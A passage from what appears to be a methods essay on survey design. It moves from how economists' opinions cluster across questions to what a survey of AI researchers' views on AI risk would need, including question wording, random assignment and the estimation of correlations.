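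Many economists did not follow the pattern. Van Gunten also grouped them by which of their answers went together. In 2011, 38% were in a group whose answers to different questions had an average correlation of nearly 0.4, ignoring sign, compared with 0.12 for the other 62%. The less aligned economists were mostly near the centre of the scale, but hedging was not the main reason. Many had definite opinions that favoured one side on some questions and the other side on others. As a group, they answered "agree with provisos" 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the aligned group.

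In 2000, the more aligned groups made up 75% of the sample. The first component hardly changed between 2000 and 2011, so the aligned share of the profession is unlikely to have actually halved, and both percentages are only rough guides.

Politics also seems to affect economists' professional work. Lakdawala (2025) reports that Republican forecasters become more optimistic than others when tax cuts are in the news. According to Columbia Business School, research by Bruce Kogut found traces of economists' political affiliations in the policy implications of their papers.

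### What an AI risk survey would need

To test whether AI researchers' views align across issues, a survey would have to ask the same people many questions on different subjects, such as how fast AI will advance, whether people could switch it off, and whether governments would react in time. Asking several versions of the extinction question would not be enough, because a high correlation between the answers would only show that people are consistent.

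The answer that expresses concern should be "agree" on some questions and "disagree" on others, or a high number on some and a low number on others. Otherwise a habit of agreeing, or of writing large numbers, could produce a strong first component by itself. This is a real risk, since participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons. The survey should also record facts such as employer and research field, so that analysts can check whether the component is related to anything beyond the answers.

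Random assignment makes this harder. In ESPAI, each person received only one of the three extinction questions, so nobody can calculate the correlation between any two of them. Correlations with a question that everyone answered only narrow the range of possible values. Suppose the general question and the loss-of-control question each have a correlation of 0.6 with the question about long-run outcomes. If a single attitude explains all the correlations, the missing one is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but the test is meant to determine whether a single attitude does explain them. Without that assumption, the missing correlation could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

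If questions were assigned independently and each of 2,778 respondents had a one-in-four chance of receiving any given question, about 174 would answer both questions in a pair, enough to estimate a rough correlation. But only about one person in a million would answer every question in a given set of ten, so an analyst would have to infer the pattern across the set by combining answers from different people.

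When random groups receive different wordings of one question, an analyst can replace each answer with its rank within its group and then combine the groups. This works if the wording moves everyone's answers up or down without changing their order. For questions on different subjects, it is better to ask everyone the same core questions and randomize only the rest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel suits this design because it surveys the same people every month, but most of them would need to keep answering. Van Gunten and colleagues left out economists who had answered less than about 60% of the questions in a wave.
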